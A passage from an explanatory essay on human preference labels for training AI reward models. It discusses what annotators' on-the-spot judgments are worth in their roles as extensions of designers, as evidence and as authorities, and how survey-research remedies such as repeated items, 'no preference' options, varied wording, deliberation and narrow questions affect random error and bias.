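The two models can fit every label equally well, because any credit for length can move from the scores into the bias term. More labels won't settle which model is correct. The developer has to decide that length is irrelevant, or run an experiment that varies length while holding quality fixed. Position on the screen is easier to handle, since everyone agrees that it is irrelevant and a developer can randomise it. So richer noise models handle scatter well, but they correct tilt only when somebody supplies information from outside the labels.

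### When a constructed label is still useful

Whether a tilt counts as an error depends on which role the developer wants annotators to play. Coyne describes three roles: extending the designers' judgment, providing evidence and exercising authority.

When annotators extend the designers' judgment, a label constructed on the spot is fine if it follows the designers' standard. The designers can check this by comparing annotators' labels with their own. OpenAI's researchers took this approach with InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. The check fails if the designers are as susceptible to fluent prose as the annotators.

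Labels constructed on the spot can also be evidence about facts. A pharmacist's label on whether a reply gives the correct dose of a medicine is useful even though the pharmacist had never seen the reply before. By Condorcet's reasoning, a majority vote makes sense if annotators are right more often than not and don't all make the same mistake. Labels from people who know nothing about dosage add only random error and bias.

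Answers constructed on the spot are a bigger problem when annotations are used as evidence of what a community thinks. Coyne's example is whether reproducing offensive words from popular music is itself offensive. The developer wants to estimate how opinion is divided, so they need the percentage on each side and not just the majority view. If most people have no view, the percentages will partly reflect how the questionnaire was designed. They may still predict how users will react when they first read a reply, because those users will also be forming an impression on the spot.

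When annotators act as authorities, by contrast, their choices count because of who they are. Coyne compares a representative group of annotators to a "mini-legislature", which might decide whether a chatbot should take a stance on a disputed election. Legislators often make up their minds during a debate, and their votes are still valid. But the designers of an annotation task choose the wording, the layout and the order of the options. Suppose 30% of the group have settled views, which split 60 to 40, and the rest would otherwise split evenly. A designer who can tilt the rest by 5 points can choose the outcome while appearing to defer to the public. Coyne warns about a related problem, in which a company claims that outsiders made a decision that it still controlled.

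### Remedies from survey research

Several of the methods survey researchers use to deal with weak opinions would be easy to apply to annotation, but there is less evidence that they produce better reward models. Ghafouri and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency would improve these models, and Wu proposes deliberation without testing it. The formula indicates which kind of error each remedy could reduce.

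Repeating items helps detect random answers, because people who guess will often contradict themselves. It doesn't detect a consistent bias, and filtering annotators this way can make the bias worse. For example, a developer might have 100 annotators. Thirty have settled views, with 18 favouring B and 12 favouring A, 50 toss a coin, and 20 always choose the longer reply, which is A. A gets 57% of the labels. If the developer keeps only people who give the same label twice, this removes half of the coin tossers but keeps everyone else, including those who always choose the longer reply. A's share rises to 59%.

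A "no preference" option can reduce both kinds of error. In the surveys about obscure laws, explicitly offering "no opinion" removed about two thirds of the baseless answers. If it did the same for the 70% of annotators without settled views, the tilt needed to reverse a 60–40 preference would rise from 4.3 to 12.9 points. If a third of the annotators with settled views also took the option to save effort, as Krosnick's work suggests some would, the tilt needed would be 8.6 points. The developer must then decide how to handle the "no preference" answers, because the basic Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow ties. Counting each tie as half a label for each side has the same effect as assigning it by a fair coin flip.

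Varying a question's wording across annotators can turn a shared bias into random variation. If half of them see a wording that nudges them towards A and half see one that nudges them equally towards B, the nudges cancel in the average. Randomising the order of the outputs cancels order effects in the same way. Neither method can remove a bias that comes from the outputs themselves, such as a preference for longer ones, unless the developer also rewrites the outputs. The wordings must also ask for the same thing. Coyne points out that "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" asks for evidence about other people, while "Which best fits company policy?" asks annotators to apply the company's judgment. Averaging the answers to those two questions would produce a number with no clear meaning.

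Wu's version of deliberation would have annotators state their criteria before they choose. Results on deliberation are mixed so far. The stop-and-think probes didn't make survey answers more stable and the AXLE conversations didn't increase agreement, but opposing arguments made judges more accurate in Carro and colleagues' experiments. However, annotators who discuss a case with each other no longer err independently. Coyne notes that in a 2022 project, Anthropic's researchers hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd but also discussed hard cases with annotators in a chat channel. If a persuasive colleague in such a channel is wrong, annotators whose separate errors would have cancelled out make the same error instead.

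Asking several narrow questions instead of one vague one has somewhat more support. Coyne recommends a separate label for each quality, such as accuracy or tone, and cites work by Hamish Ivison and colleagues in which annotations of individual aspects outperformed overall judgments. Narrow questions leave annotators less freedom to choose a standard on the spot, and let a developer get accuracy labels from specialists and tone labels from anyone. Even with narrow questions, a long, fluent reply can still look more accurate than it is.
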